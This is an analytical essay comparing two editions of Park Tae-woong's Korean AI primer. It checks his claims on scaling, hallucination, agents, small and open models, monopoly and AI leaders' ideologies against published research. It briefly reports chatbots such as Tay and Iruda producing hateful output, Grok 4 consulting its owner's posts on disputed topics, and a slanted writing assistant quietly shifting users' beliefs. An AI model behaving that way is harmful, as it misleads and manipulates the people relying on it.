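# Park Tae-woong's AI Lectures, from the 2023 edition to the 2025 edition

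## Who is Park Tae-woong, and what did his 2023 lectures say?

Park Tae-woong (박태웅) is a South Korean technology executive turned writer and lecturer who has written a series of introductory books on artificial intelligence. The first, *Park Tae-woong's AI Lecture* (박태웅의 AI 강의), appeared in 2023, soon after OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. A much longer version, *Park Tae-woong's AI Lecture 2025*, followed on 30 September 2024. In both, Park explains how AI works to readers with no technical training, then discusses the shocks he expects from it and the countermeasures he recommends.

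Park studied business at Seoul National University and served as vice president of KTH, an internet subsidiary of the telecoms company KT, and of Open Cyber University, which teaches online. In 2021 he received the Bronze Tower Order of Industrial Service Merit, a state decoration, for his contributions to information and communications. These details come from The Asia Business Daily's *Taeung Park, Chairman of Noksuh Forum, to Give 'AI Lecture' in Jangseong*, a July 2025 notice of a public talk in a county in the south-west of the country. By then he also headed a project called "Questions for All Q" at the Institute for Democracy, the think tank of the Democratic Party, so he is not politically neutral. The forum he chairs takes its name from *noksuh* (녹서), Korean for green paper, a document in which a government puts questions to the public before it settles a policy.

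The same notice lists an earlier book, *Waking Up in an Advanced Country*. The title refers to South Korea becoming a rich country so quickly that its people could feel they had slept through the change. Park reverses the phrase in the last lecture of the 2025 edition, which offers advice on how not to wake up in a backward country. His work on AI is partly a continuation of a longer argument about whether a country that grew rich by catching up can stop behaving like a latecomer.

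Park has a reputation for making difficult technology easy to understand. The publisher's promotional description of the 2025 edition, which appears in machine translation in Librairie Coréenne's *Park Tae-woong's AI Lecture 2025*, calls him the "IT Sage". It also says the 2023 book was selected as an outstanding educational title for young people and chosen by readers as the best book on AI. In *AI 폭주시대, 인간은 어떻게 중심을 잡아야 할까*, a review for the news site ZDNet Korea, Kim Ik-hyun (2026) also describes Park as a sage of AI, and credits him with working directly from Korean and foreign papers and giving easy, accurate explanations. The blogger recur (2025) was less enthusiastic in *박태웅의 AI 강의 2025*, giving the second edition three stars. recur liked its concern for society and policy, which is hard to find in other AI books, but thought the policy proposals were short on detail and the book might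 be too thick for some readers.

### The two editions

HanbitBiz published the 2023 edition at 240 pages and 16,700 won. The 2025 edition, which came out little more than a year later, has 420 pages. By page count it is 75% longer, though the publisher describes it as more than twice as thick. A third edition, for 2026, has since come out. According to Kim, Park opens it by reviewing six predictions he made in the second.

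The first book was shorter and narrower in subject. The Asia Business Daily's *An AI Lecture That Couldn't Be Easier*, a column of extracts with a short introduction, presents it as a book about ChatGPT in which Park explains terms such as reinforcement learning, tokens, plugins (which connected ChatGPT to outside services) and APIs (which let other software use a model). Lecture 1, "Emerging Between Amazement and Fear", covers what ChatGPT is and why it makes things up. In Lecture 2, "Why Did We Become Enthusiastic About ChatGPT?", Park attributes the excitement to scale and the ability to use ordinary language. The extracts' page numbers show that Lecture 2 runs to at least page 105, so these two lectures fill over two fifths of the book. At most 135 pages remain for everything else, including the social shocks and countermeasures that the newspaper identifies as the book's other main concern.

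The second edition keeps much of this opening, at least in outline. Hallucination has its own heading in the new Lecture 2, and Lecture 3 now opens with the question of why people were so excited about ChatGPT. Both come one place later because the 2025 edition, which has six lectures, begins with a new one on trends.

Public material covers the 2025 edition much better than the 2023 edition. For 2025 there is a complete contents list, eleven extracts with page numbers, and reviews. For 2023 there are only three extracts, two lecture titles and a newspaper's summary. Where extracts from both editions cover the same ground, comparing them can show whether Park changed his view. A topic's absence from the 2023 extracts proves very little, because he may have covered it elsewhere in the book. Only a comparison of the two full Korean texts could show what is new, what he cut and what he reworded.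 The English translation on the bookshop page, which turns Meta's Llama models into "Rama", is too rough to support an argument about Park's tone.

### Why ChatGPT invents concertos

ChatGPT runs on a large language model, a program trained on a very large amount of text to predict which piece of text comes next. These pieces, called tokens, are words or parts of words. The program takes a sequence of tokens, computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next, and adds one of the likelier ones to the end. It repeats this several hundred times to produce a three-paragraph answer.

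The probabilities depend on the model's parameters, the numbers inside it that training adjusts. They start out more or less random. The computer takes a stretch of real text, checks how much probability the model gave to the token that came next, and shifts each parameter slightly in the direction that would have raised that probability. After enough repetitions, the parameters encode a great deal of grammar and fact, because both help predict the next token. The number of parameters is a rough measure of a model's size.

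Park writes in Lecture 1 that ChatGPT, when asked for Mozart's cello concertos, may list five, although no such concertos exist. Each comes with a Köchel number, the catalogue number that places a work in the order of Mozart's output. Park attributes the error to ChatGPT's training. OpenAI trained it to produce the most plausible next words, not to judge whether something is true, and the most plausible words after a request for a composer's concertos are a numbered list in the usual format. A fluent statement by a model that is false or invented is called a hallucination.

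The example is well chosen. The catalogue numbers would persuade a reader that someone had looked the works up, and the model produces them, as it does the titles, because real lists of Mozart's works have them. The number five may well come from text about Mozart's five well-attested violin concertos, though that is a guess.

Park then says that ChatGPT is a bit like a person with a habit of making up stories. This comparison is easier for beginners than the explanation before it but less accurate, because a person who makes up stories usually has some idea of what really happened. The procedure Park has just described has no step that checks a sentence against the world, so it produces true and invented answers in the same way. He also leaves out that, after the prediction training, OpenAI trained ChatGPT further on human judgments of its answers, which took truthfulness into account. This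 makes invention rarer, but it does not add a step that checks answers against the world.

### Scale, and the race that follows from it

Park's first reason for the excitement is what he calls the law of scale. A language model gets better with more computing power, more training data or more parameters, and better still when all three grow together. He argues that differences between models matter much less, so the most important thing a company can do is scale up. He sees the race between companies as the natural result, and cites an early 2023 *Time* cover about an AI arms race that was changing everything.

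The research behind this is solid. Brown and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, the paper in which OpenAI introduced the model GPT-3, trained eight models of increasing size, from 125 million parameters to 175 billion. They measured the loss, which is the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability that the model gave to the token that really came next. A lower loss means better prediction. Across the models it followed a simple curve:

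L ≈ 2.57 × C^(−0.048)

Here C is the computing power spent on training. The small exponent matters for Park's argument because ten times the computing power lowers the loss by only about 10%, and the next 10% reduction takes another tenfold increase. Improvement was therefore dependable, but each step was far more expensive than the last. This is a better argument for expecting an arms race than the magazine cover, because a company that believes in the curve has a reason to keep spending, and one that can't find the money drops out.

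Park illustrates the scale of ChatGPT with three figures, and they hold up less well against the same paper.

| | Park's 2023 figure for ChatGPT | Brown and colleagues on GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 175 billion | 175 billion |
| Training text | "5 trillion documents" | about 499 billion tokens in the collection, of which training used 300 billion |
| Chips | 10,000 Nvidia A100s | Nvidia V100s, with no number given |

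The parameter count is right for GPT-3, but ChatGPT was built on a later series, GPT-3.5, whose size OpenAI had not published. Park applied the older model's figure to the newer one, as many people did in 2023.

The figure of five trillion documents can't be right. Even at a hundred tokens each, they would come to 500 trillion tokens, a thousand times the whole GPT-3 collection. Most likely, someone took a figure of about 500 billion tokens, made it ten times too large and wrote "documents" instead of "tokens". The English text doesn't show whether Park, one of his sources or the newspaper's translator made the mistake.

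Nvidia announced the A100, the successor to the V100, only two weeks before the GPT-3 paper came out, too late for OpenAI to have trained GPT-3 on it. Microsoft did build OpenAI a supercomputer with 10,000 graphics chips in 2020, which may be where the number comes from. OpenAI could have used A100s for ChatGPT in 2022, in which case Park's list combines GPT-3's parameters with ChatGPT's hardware.

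His main point still holds, since a beginner mainly needs to remember that the numbers are enormous. But the errors qualify Kim's praise for accuracy, and they are a reason to check any figure in the series before repeating it.

The claim that differences between models hardly matter has a more serious problem. By Park's own figures, ChatGPT was no bigger than GPT-3, which software developers had been using since 2020 without attracting much public attention. Scale alone therefore can't explain ChatGPT's impact at the end of 2022. Part of the explanation is its further training on human judgments. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang and colleagues (2022) had people write example answers and rank GPT-3's outputs, then used both to train the model to follow instructions. Their evaluators preferred the answers of a version with 1.3 billion parameters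 to those of the original, which was more than a hundred times as large at 175 billion. Park does explain reinforcement learning, the method behind the last stage of that training, in the 2023 book, but his passage on scale gives size nearly all the credit. The 2025 edition gives small models their own heading, which raises the question of how far he kept that emphasis.

### Giving orders in ordinary language

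Park's second reason better explains the timing. He writes that for the first time in history, people can tell machines what they want in everyday language, as if they were talking to a person. Previously, anyone who wanted to instruct a computer had to learn a programming language such as C++, Java or Python.

Taken literally, this claim is too strong. Joseph Weizenbaum's program ELIZA held typed conversations in English in the 1960s, and Apple's Siri had been taking spoken requests since 2011. Most people who used computers before ChatGPT had never written code; they clicked on things. But the older conversational programs could handle only a short list of requests that their designers had foreseen, and they failed at anything else. ChatGPT had no such list. It would take a request for a condolence letter, a summary of a contract or a working program in Python, and would usually return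 something usable. If Park means that ordinary language became a general way of giving a computer instructions, he is right, and that is a bigger change than another jump in size would have been.

His two reasons are also more closely connected than they look. Brown and colleagues' main finding in the GPT-3 paper was that a user could set the model a new task by describing it in words and adding a few examples, with no further training. They also found that larger models made better use of those examples than smaller ones did. So the ability to take instructions in plain language came partly from scale. Training on human feedback then made that ability dependable enough for people who had never heard of GPT-3.

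## What did the 2025 edition add on models, agents and the AI race?

Park opens the 2025 edition with a new lecture on six trends: AI as an operating system, context-aware interfaces, AI as a partner, multimodal models, cheaper, faster and smaller models, and humanoid robots. Lecture 3 covers step-by-step reasoning, agents, open models and small models. Many of these passages contain predictions, some of which can now be checked. Kim Ik-hyun reports that Park returns to them in the 2026 edition, asking whether AI really took the place of the operating system and whether humanoids entered factories.

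### The six trends

Park expects AI to become a shared layer like an operating system, with nearly all software connecting to a model in some way. An operating system such as Windows sits between a computer's hardware and its other programs, so a word processor saves a file through Windows instead of controlling the disk itself. In an extract from page 26 that Librairie Coréenne reproduces, he writes that by the end of 2025, programs that connect to AI will probably outnumber those that don't.

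Park was right about the direction but too early on the date, and if one counts program by program, his prediction almost certainly didn't come true. In August 2025 the research firm Gartner estimated that fewer than 5% of business applications had a task-specific AI agent, and predicted 40% by the end of 2026. That figure alone isn't conclusive, because Park's category is wider and would include a program with a chatbot in its help menu. Spending also suggests that the share was small. Kim Tae-hyung (2026), in the newspaper column *AI 시대의 사고전환, AI 네이티브 싱킹〈하〉*, cites a Gartner forecast that spending on agents and assistants will rise from $30 billion in 2026 to $67 billion in 2027. Gartner had earlier forecast about $1.4 trillion for all software in 2026, which would make their share about 2%. Park's prediction looks more accurate if one weights programs by how much people use them, since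 by the end of 2025 Microsoft had put its assistant Copilot into Windows and Office, and Google had put Gemini into Gmail and Docs.

With an interface that understands context, the user no longer has to file information or search for it. In June 2024, Apple gave the example of someone asking their phone when their mother's flight lands. The assistant finds the flight in an old email and looks up its status. The publisher presents all six trends as already becoming real and names Apple's system as an example, but Apple postponed this version of Siri in March 2025. The prediction that people will rely on AI as a partner in every task is too vague to test.

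A multimodal model handles images, sound or video as well as text. Typically, the software cuts a picture into small squares and converts each into a list of numbers like those it uses for tokens, so that one network can process both. OpenAI's GPT-4o, which came out in May 2024, takes in sound directly and replies in about a third of a second. In ChatGPT's earlier voice mode, one model turned speech into text, GPT-4 produced a reply, and a third model read it aloud. This took 5.4 seconds on average, and GPT-4 never received the speaker's tone of voice. This trend was therefore already largely under way in 2024.

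Park is interested in humanoid robots for more than their usefulness. On page 44 he reports that some AI scientists think a system needs a body to be truly intelligent, because a body can help it acquire a model of the world, such as a sense of what happens to a cup when something pushes it. The publisher expects humanoids to become mainstream. In March 2026 Kim Ik-hyun wrote that they were entering factories, hospitals and living rooms, but he gave no numbers, so his account suggests that their use is growing without showing how widespread it is. Recent work in robotics gives little support to the argument that intelligence requires a body. The robot models of DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, build on Gemini, a general model that learned first from text, images and video.

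### Step-by-step reasoning and agents

A language model does a fixed amount of computation for each token, so it struggles to answer a question with several steps in one go. If it writes out the steps first, each intermediate result becomes part of the text it uses to compute the next token. Researchers call this chain of thought, and Park gives it a heading in Lecture 3. In the 2022 paper *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Jason Wei and colleagues at Google tested it by putting eight solved examples before each school maths problem. Google's largest model, PaLM, solved 18% of the problems when the examples gave only answers and 57% when they showed the working.

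On 12 September 2024, eighteen days before Park's book came out, OpenAI released a preview of o1, a model it had trained to reason at length before answering. On a qualifying exam for the US mathematical olympiad, GPT-4o solved 12% of the problems and the full o1 solved 74%. Park has no heading for o1, probably because it came out too late for him to include. His readers would have learned about step-by-step reasoning mainly as a prompting technique, while developers were making it part of training.

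Park pairs ChatGPT with LangChain in a heading on the natural-language interface. LangChain is a free software library, first released in October 2022, that lets programmers connect a language model to documents, search engines and other programs. Park had already explained plugins in the 2023 edition, so the idea of a model using outside tools wasn't new to the series. He also gives agents their own heading in the 2025 edition.

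An agent is an AI system that carries out a task in several steps with such tools. Kim Seoung-bum (2025), in *LLM vs. AI Agent*, a note from Korea University, describes a loop in which the system interprets the request, gathers information, makes a plan, acts, and revises the plan in the light of what it observes. Suppose someone asks an agent to book a train from Seoul to Busan on Friday evening and put it in their calendar:

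1. A program sends the request to a language model, with a list of available tools: a timetable search, a booking service and a calendar.
2. The model produces a line of text that names the timetable search and gives the route and date. The program runs the search and adds the results to the model's input.
3. The model selects the 18:30 train and produces a booking command, but the booking service returns a message that the train is full.
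4. With that message in its input, the model selects the 19:00 train, and this booking succeeds.
5. The model produces a calendar command with the confirmed time, then a short message to the user.

The model only produces text, and the program around it does the searching and booking. Changing that program can greatly affect the results. PyTorchKR's *AI 현황 보고서(State of AI) 2026* (2026), a Korean summary of a yearly report from the investment firm Air Street Capital, notes that the model GLM-5.1's score on 100 programming tasks rose from 52.5% to 65.5% after changes to its tools, context and feedback, with the same parameters.

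Long tasks are difficult because errors accumulate. If each step succeeds 95% of the time and nothing catches the failures, a ten-step task succeeds only about 60% of the time (0.95^10). This is why it is important to observe results, as in the example of the full train.

Agents were already a current topic in Korea before Park's new edition. Kang Song-hee's *AI 에이전트의 현주소와 전망, 우리에게 기회는 있는가?* (2024) begins with a November 2023 blog post in which Bill Gates predicted that people would no longer need different apps for different tasks, because they could just say what they wanted done. Park's trends on operating systems and context are close to this widely discussed idea.

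### Can hallucination disappear?

On page 102, Park writes that GPT-4 Turbo hallucinates noticeably less than ChatGPT did and that hallucination continues to decline, but that nobody can eliminate it from current large language models. He compares it to one side of a coin. This is consistent with the 2023 extracts published by the Asia Business Daily, where he traces invented answers to training for plausibility, but it adds a forecast.

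A year later, *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a September 2025 paper by Adam Kalai and colleagues, written mainly at OpenAI, gave him partial support. It proves a minimum error rate for a model trained only to predict text, provided the model's probabilities are well calibrated. The paper uses the example of birthdays, which a model cannot work out from any pattern. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The number of facts that appear only once indicates how many others are missing altogether, and the model can only guess at those.

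But a model can also answer that it doesn't know. Kalai and colleagues argue that developers discourage this, because most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or a blank. A guess can then only help. They propose telling the model a confidence threshold *t* and deducting *t*/(1−*t*) points for each error. If the model has a probability *p* of being right, the average gain from answering is

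p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is positive only when *p* is greater than *t*. With a threshold of 75%, an error costs three points, and a model that is 60% sure does better to leave the question blank.

OpenAI's own results on a test of obscure facts show how much this matters. Its model o4-mini declined 1% of the questions, got 75% wrong and got 24% right. GPT-5-thinking-mini declined 52%, got only 26% wrong and got almost as many right, at 22%. Park's forecast has held so far, since general chatbots still hallucinate, though less often. But his coin comparison is too strong. A system that declined every question it was unsure of could avoid inventing facts, though it would answer fewer questions.

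### Open models and the size of Llama 3.1

Park explains the value of open source with the example of code that displays a chart. Once someone has written it properly, nobody else has to write it again. He also calls Meta's Llama models open source, though "open-weight" is the more exact term for models that anyone can download and run. Programmers can read and correct the chart code, but Meta published Llama's parameters without its training data, and nobody can work out why the model made a mistake by reading 405 billion numbers.

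His account of Llama 3.1, which Meta released on 23 July 2024, needs some correction. He calls it the largest open-source model so far, but the data company Snowflake had released a larger one, Arctic, with 480 billion parameters, that April. He also writes that Meta claimed Llama outperformed GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but Meta described it as competitive with them. In Meta's published results, Llama scored 89.0% on the programming test HumanEval, behind GPT-4o at 90.2% and Claude at 92.0%.

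Park then compares Llama's 405 billion parameters with 1.8 trillion for GPT-4 and concludes that Llama performs similarly at less than a third of the size. On those figures it is less than a quarter of the size (22.5%). But OpenAI never published GPT-4's size, and the 1.8 trillion figure comes from leaks. The research firm SemiAnalysis, which published a detailed version in July 2023, described GPT-4 as a mixture of experts, a design in which each token passes through only part of the network, and reported that it uses about 280 billion parameters per token. Llama 3.1 uses all 405 billion, so if the leak is accurate, Llama needs less memory but about 45% more computation per token. Park also applies GPT-4's reported size to a performance claim about GPT-4o, whose size OpenAI hasn't published either.

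His broader expectation about open models has held up much better. Air Street Capital forecast that an open model would surpass OpenAI's o1, and PyTorchKR notes that R1, an open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, later did.

### Small models and the law of scale

In 2023 Park called scaling up the most important factor in AI. On page 196 of the 2025 edition, he says models will inevitably get smaller because current ones cost too much and use too much hardware and electricity. He notes that OpenAI, Microsoft, Google, Meta and Apple are all releasing small models that rival earlier large ones. This is the clearest sign that his technical views may have changed.

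The two positions are mostly compatible. Of the three ingredients in Park's law of scale, miniaturisation reduces only the parameters. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind worked out how these trade off in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, a paper of 2022. They fitted a formula for the loss, or prediction error:

L = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

Here N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The 1.69 is the error that remains however large the model, because text is partly unpredictable. The other two terms shrink as the model and its training text grow, so more text can make up for fewer parameters. Applying the formula to GPT-3 and the smallest Llama 3.1 model gives the following:

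| | GPT-3 | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 175 billion | 8 billion |
| Training tokens | 300 billion | about 15 trillion |
| Error due to limited parameters | 0.061 | 0.175 |
| Error due to limited text | 0.251 | 0.084 |
| Predicted loss | 2.002 | 1.949 |

The constants come from DeepMind's models and data, so these values are only a rough guide to other companies' models. Still, they show how a model with 1/22 as many parameters as GPT-3 could predict text slightly better. Training the small model took about 2.3 times as much computation, but it needs far less to produce each token. Developers also often train small models on a larger model's outputs, a method called distillation, so a company that wants a good small model has a reason to build a large one first.

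Park's 2023 remark that differences between models hardly matter is now harder to defend. If new small models rival old large ones, training methods and data must account for much of their performance. Park's emphasis shifted, but he didn't abandon the law of scale.

Park's evidence on the cost of large models is uneven. Meta did use up to 16,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for Llama 3.1. At 700 watts each, they draw about 11 megawatts, enough for roughly 9,000 American homes, so Park is right that this would power thousands of households. But his figure of 3.7 trillion won for training ChatGPT can't be right. That is about $2.7 billion at 2024 exchange rates, whereas Stanford University's AI Index for 2024 estimated $78 million for GPT-4, a later and more capable model, and OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman said only that it cost more than $100 million. At $2.50 per chip-hour, $2.7 billion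 would rent Meta's 16,000 chips for nearly eight years, while Meta needed them for the equivalent of about 80 days. *The Information* reported in July 2024 that OpenAI might spend up to $3 billion on training that year, so perhaps Park or his source mistook a year's spending on all models for the cost of one.

He could have made a better argument from the cost of using models, because a company trains a model once but pays to run it for every answer. The "cheaper" part of his forecast has proved very accurate. PyTorchKR reports that the cost of running a model to reach a given score has fallen by about 47% a quarter since 2023, or about 92% a year.

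### DeepSeek and the race after September 2024

DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model, on 20 January 2025, less than four months after Park's book came out. R1 scored 79.8% on the olympiad qualifying exam, against 79.2% for o1 in DeepSeek's comparison. DeepSeek also used R1's outputs to train smaller models. One with 7 billion parameters scored 55.5%, against 9.3% for GPT-4o. R1 combined reasoning, open models and miniaturisation, which Park had discussed under separate headings.

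R1's release also began to change expectations in Korea, according to Lee Hong-joo's *AI들의 풍경* (2025). Lee recalls that by late 2024 many people in Korean companies thought it practically impossible to build their own foundation model (a large general model that others can adapt) because they couldn't get as many chips as the American companies.

The expensive race Park described in 2023 has continued despite these developments. Reasoning models improve when they use more computation on each answer, which gives companies another reason to buy chips even as the price of each token falls. According to PyTorchKR's summary, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google lead the field in 2026, and the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic rose from about $30 billion at the start of the year to $105 billion by late summer.

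## Did his assessment of the risks change?

Park's view of the everyday harms of AI probably changed little between the editions, though the evidence is indirect because none of the published 2023 extracts deals with them. More clearly, by 2025 he was also writing about the beliefs of the people who run AI companies and arguing that their power extends to ideas.

### The harms, item by item

Lecture 4 of the 2025 edition is devoted to the harms, and its title compares the spread of AI to the opening of Pandora's box. The Asia Business Daily confirms that Park wrote about social shocks in 2023 but doesn't list them. The table therefore pairs each harm with something that had made it a public issue before the first book came out. Except in the last row, these aren't necessarily Park's own examples.

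| Item in the 2025 edition | Earlier public example | Kept, expanded or new? |
|---|---|---|
| Gary Marcus's five concerns | Marcus's essay on ChatGPT, December 2022 | 2023 text not available |
| Polluted data | Microsoft's chatbot Tay, 2016 | 2023 text not available |
| Discrimination reproduced by training | Amazon's hiring program, 2018 | 2023 text not available |
| Right to be forgotten | EU court ruling against Google, 2014 | 2023 text not available |
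| Copyright | Getty Images' lawsuits against Stability AI, early 2023 | 2023 text not available |
| Decline of search | Microsoft's chatbot in Bing, February 2023 | 2023 text not available |
| Natural monopoly | Park's 2023 passage on scale and the arms race | Premise kept; conclusion not available |

Park could have written all these headings in spring 2023. Two more headings in the same lecture, on OpenAI's secrecy and Microsoft's ethics team, concern events of March 2023. He probably carried much of the lecture over from the 2023 edition, though he may have expanded it. According to the publisher's description, reproduced by Librairie Coréenne, the new edition gives a lot of space to the companies' unethical policies and lack of transparency.

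Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longstanding critic of language models, warned in his 2022 essay *AI's Jurassic Park Moment* that they would make disinformation almost free to produce. Anyone flooding a forum with plausible false posts no longer has to pay people to write them, while the people who check posts work no faster than before.

Polluted data can mean that bad material gets into a model's training, as when Twitter users taught Tay to post racist messages within a day. It can also mean that developers train new models on text that old ones wrote. Suppose a phrase occurs in one in a thousand of a model's sentences, and a developer trains the next model on a thousand of them. The chance that none of them contains the phrase is 0.999^1000, or about 37%, and the new model is then unlikely to bring it back. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues tested this in a 2024 paper in *Nature*, training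 each model on the output of the one before. The ninth model responded to a prompt about medieval church towers with a list of jackrabbits. But Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues found in the same year that developers can avoid this collapse by keeping the human text and adding the generated text to it.

A program can learn to discriminate from its training data even when nobody intends it. Amazon used ten years of CVs, most of them from men, to train a program to rate job applicants, and it learned to mark down CVs containing the word "women's". In 2021, the Korean start-up Scatter Lab withdrew its chatbot Iruda after it made hateful remarks about minorities. The privacy regulator fined the company for training Iruda on people's private messages, so the case also belongs under Park's heading on the right to be forgotten.

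That right lets people ask for the removal of information about themselves. Google can delete a link from its search index, but a language model spreads what it learns across billions of parameters, and no single parameter holds a person's name. The only sure way to remove the information is to retrain the model without the text, at the full cost of training. Park pairs this problem with copyright. Both problems arose because the companies copied enormous amounts of text without asking the people who wrote it or appeared in it.

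He also pairs the end of search with the disappearance of the original. A search engine sends readers to the original page, whereas a chatbot gives them a new text and may leave them no reason to visit it. The Pew Research Center found that in March 2025, American Google users clicked on an ordinary search result in 8% of visits to results pages with an AI summary and 15% of visits to those without one. Pew didn't assign the summaries at random, so some of the gap may come from the kinds of question that trigger them. If the effect is as large as it looks, websites will lose the income that pays for new writing, and the models will have less of it to learn from.

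### From the cost of training to monopoly

The monopoly argument builds on Park's 2023 point that the law of scale leads to a spending race. According to recur, the 2025 edition adds that as the resources required grow, the industry drifts naturally towards monopoly. The few companies that can still afford them then decide who may use their models and on what terms, while everyone else builds on those models. The leaders of these companies end up making decisions that affect everybody.

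Economists call an industry a natural monopoly when one company can supply the whole market more cheaply than two or more could. Water pipes are the usual example. For a language model, the average cost of an answer is

F/q + c

where F is the cost of training, q the number of answers the company sells and c the cost of producing each one. Suppose training costs $100 million and each answer costs another 0.2 cents. A company that sells 100 billion answers has an average cost of 0.3 cents. A rival with a tenth of the customers pays 1.2 cents, so it must charge four times as much to break even.

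This advantage fades as the market grows. If there were demand for a trillion answers, two companies could split it evenly and each would pay only 0.01 cents more per answer than a monopolist. Park's argument therefore works only if the arms race keeps raising F along with the market. In *Sunk Costs and Market Structure* (1991), the economist John Sutton found that where companies compete by spending on quality, a growing market doesn't let in many small rivals, because the leaders raise their spending with it. But his theory predicts a few large companies rather than one, which fits AI better than natural monopoly does, since OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are still competing for the lead.

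Park's own chapters on open-weight and small models also weaken his argument here. A company that can download a good model doesn't have to pay to train one. These models limit what the leading AI companies can charge for older abilities, though they do less to help anyone compete at the frontier.

### OpenAI and Microsoft

On page 239 Park accuses OpenAI of becoming closed. He writes that since GPT-4 the company has withheld the size of its models, the hardware, the training data and the training method, and has offered outside developers only an API. He finds this strange given the company's founding principles.

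His description is accurate. When OpenAI announced its founding in December 2015, it said it would strongly encourage its researchers to publish and would share any patents with the world. Its GPT-4 report leaves out everything on Park's list. OpenAI gave two reasons, competition and safety, but Park mentions only corporate confidentiality. The safety reason has some merit, since nobody can recall a dangerous model once its parameters are public. But OpenAI's founders had planned to be less open almost from the start. In January 2016 its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, emailed the others that it was fine not to share the science, as long as everyone benefited from the results. That email, which OpenAI itself published in 2024, strengthens Park's charge because OpenAI had told the public something different. OpenAI has since become a little more open, releasing two open-weight models in August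 2025.

Park also quotes Sam Altman, but the machine translation garbles the quotation into a remark about AI breaking down. It probably comes from a February 2023 *Forbes* interview in which Altman speculated that very advanced AI might break capitalism. He thought companies would then need a different structure and that no single company should own the technology. Park criticizes Altman by this standard, which is fair.

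The Microsoft story comes from the newsletter Platformer, which reported in March 2023 that the company had dismissed its whole ethics and society team during a round of 10,000 job cuts. The team, which had about 30 people at its largest and seven at the end, was responsible for turning Microsoft's principles into changes in its products. But Microsoft kept a separate Office of Responsible AI, which writes the company's rules. Platformer also obtained a recording in which a manager told staff that senior executives were pressing hard to get OpenAI's models to customers quickly. The recording is better evidence than the dismissals that the race puts pressure on safety work, because the dismissals might have been ordinary cost-cutting.

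### The unelected super-elite

The publisher cites the section on the leaders' beliefs as one way the new edition goes deeper, and it is the section most likely to have been added. The word "unelected" comes from the March 2023 open letter that called for a pause in large AI experiments, so Park could have used it in the first book. But one of the three movements he discusses was little known outside the internet until later that year.

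**Effective altruism** is a movement that tries to use evidence and calculation to work out how to do the most good with a given amount of money or time. It developed around Oxford philosophers from about 2009 and at first dealt mainly with global poverty.

**Longtermism** is the view that improving the distant future is one of the most important moral tasks of the present. In a 2013 paper, the philosopher Nick Bostrom illustrated the case for it by supposing that the future could hold at least 10^16 human lives. Cutting the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point (10^−8) would then be worth 100 million lives in expectation. Critics object that almost any present harm looks small beside such a figure.

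**Effective accelerationism**, often written e/acc, holds that technology and markets should advance as fast as possible. It began online in 2022, and its name is a play on effective altruism. The investor Marc Andreessen brought its ideas to a wide audience in October 2023 with *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, where he wrote that slowing AI down would cause deaths.

On page 363 Park argues that people with such ideas are in charge of the world's main AI projects, so everyone else has to adopt their ideas without knowing it. He adds that the super-elite may come to monopolise ideology as well as technology, and gives this as another reason for international rules. LaFrance (2024) had similarly argued that the technology world now had a political ideology of its own, in *The Despots of Silicon Valley*, an essay published in *The Atlantic* six months before his book. She opens with an example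 older than any of these movements, in which the young Mark Zuckerberg offers a friend personal information on thousands of Harvard students.

There is some evidence that models can pass on ideas in this way. Maurice Jakesch and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write about whether social media is good for society, and gave some of them a writing assistant that favoured one side. The assistant changed what people wrote and what they said they believed afterwards, and many didn't notice its slant. A company's leader can also affect a model quite directly. In July 2025, users found that Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI, sometimes searched for Musk's posts before answering questions on disputed subjects.

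The weakness in Park's argument is the idea of a monopoly, because the movements he groups together disagree about AI. Many effective altruists and longtermists regard it as a possible cause of human extinction and want to slow it down, while accelerationists think the danger lies in that fear. Chen Yun's Chinese article on governance, *AI 时代的数智治理* (2025), treats effective accelerationism and the belief in "superalignment" (keeping very powerful AI in line with human aims) as opposed philosophies. The industry's leaders also disagree about whether AI could kill everyone, so the industry doesn't have a single ideology.

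Adherents of all three have also answered charges like his:

- The longtermist William MacAskill, in *What We Owe the Future* (2022), gives a chapter to the danger that one group uses AI to fix its values in place for good. He thinks even well-meaning people shouldn't do this, because every past generation has been wrong about something important.
- Helen Toner answered the charge of ideology in the title of a 2014 post, *Effective Altruism is a Question (not an ideology)*. The question is how to do the most good, and members should drop any answer that turns out to be wrong. Toner later joined OpenAI's board, which dismissed Altman in November 2023, and lost her seat when he returned days later.
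- Andreessen, in *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023), agrees that a cartel is a danger but expects regulation to create it. Large companies would use exaggerated fears to win rules that small competitors can't afford to follow.

MacAskill's reply is the most damaging to Park's argument, because MacAskill, a longtermist, had described the monopoly of ideas as a catastrophe two years before Park's book. Toner's is less convincing. A movement can be open to revision and still have money and settled priorities, and in 2017 Open Philanthropy, a foundation close to effective altruism, gave OpenAI $30 million. Andreessen's firm invests in AI companies, so he has an interest in light rules, but his objection bears directly on Park's remedy, since rules can break up power or protect it depending on what they require and who has to follow them.

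Park could reply that the disagreement is among a few hundred people, and that the public has no vote in it whichever side wins. That is a better argument than the one about ideology, and it doesn't require the elite to agree on anything.

### Extinction, or who holds power?

Park seems to take catastrophe seriously. One heading in Lecture 4 is "Don't Look Up?", after the 2021 film in which politicians and a technology billionaire ignore scientists' warnings about a comet. The physicist Max Tegmark had used the same comparison in *Time* in April 2023, in an essay on the risk that AI will wipe out humanity.

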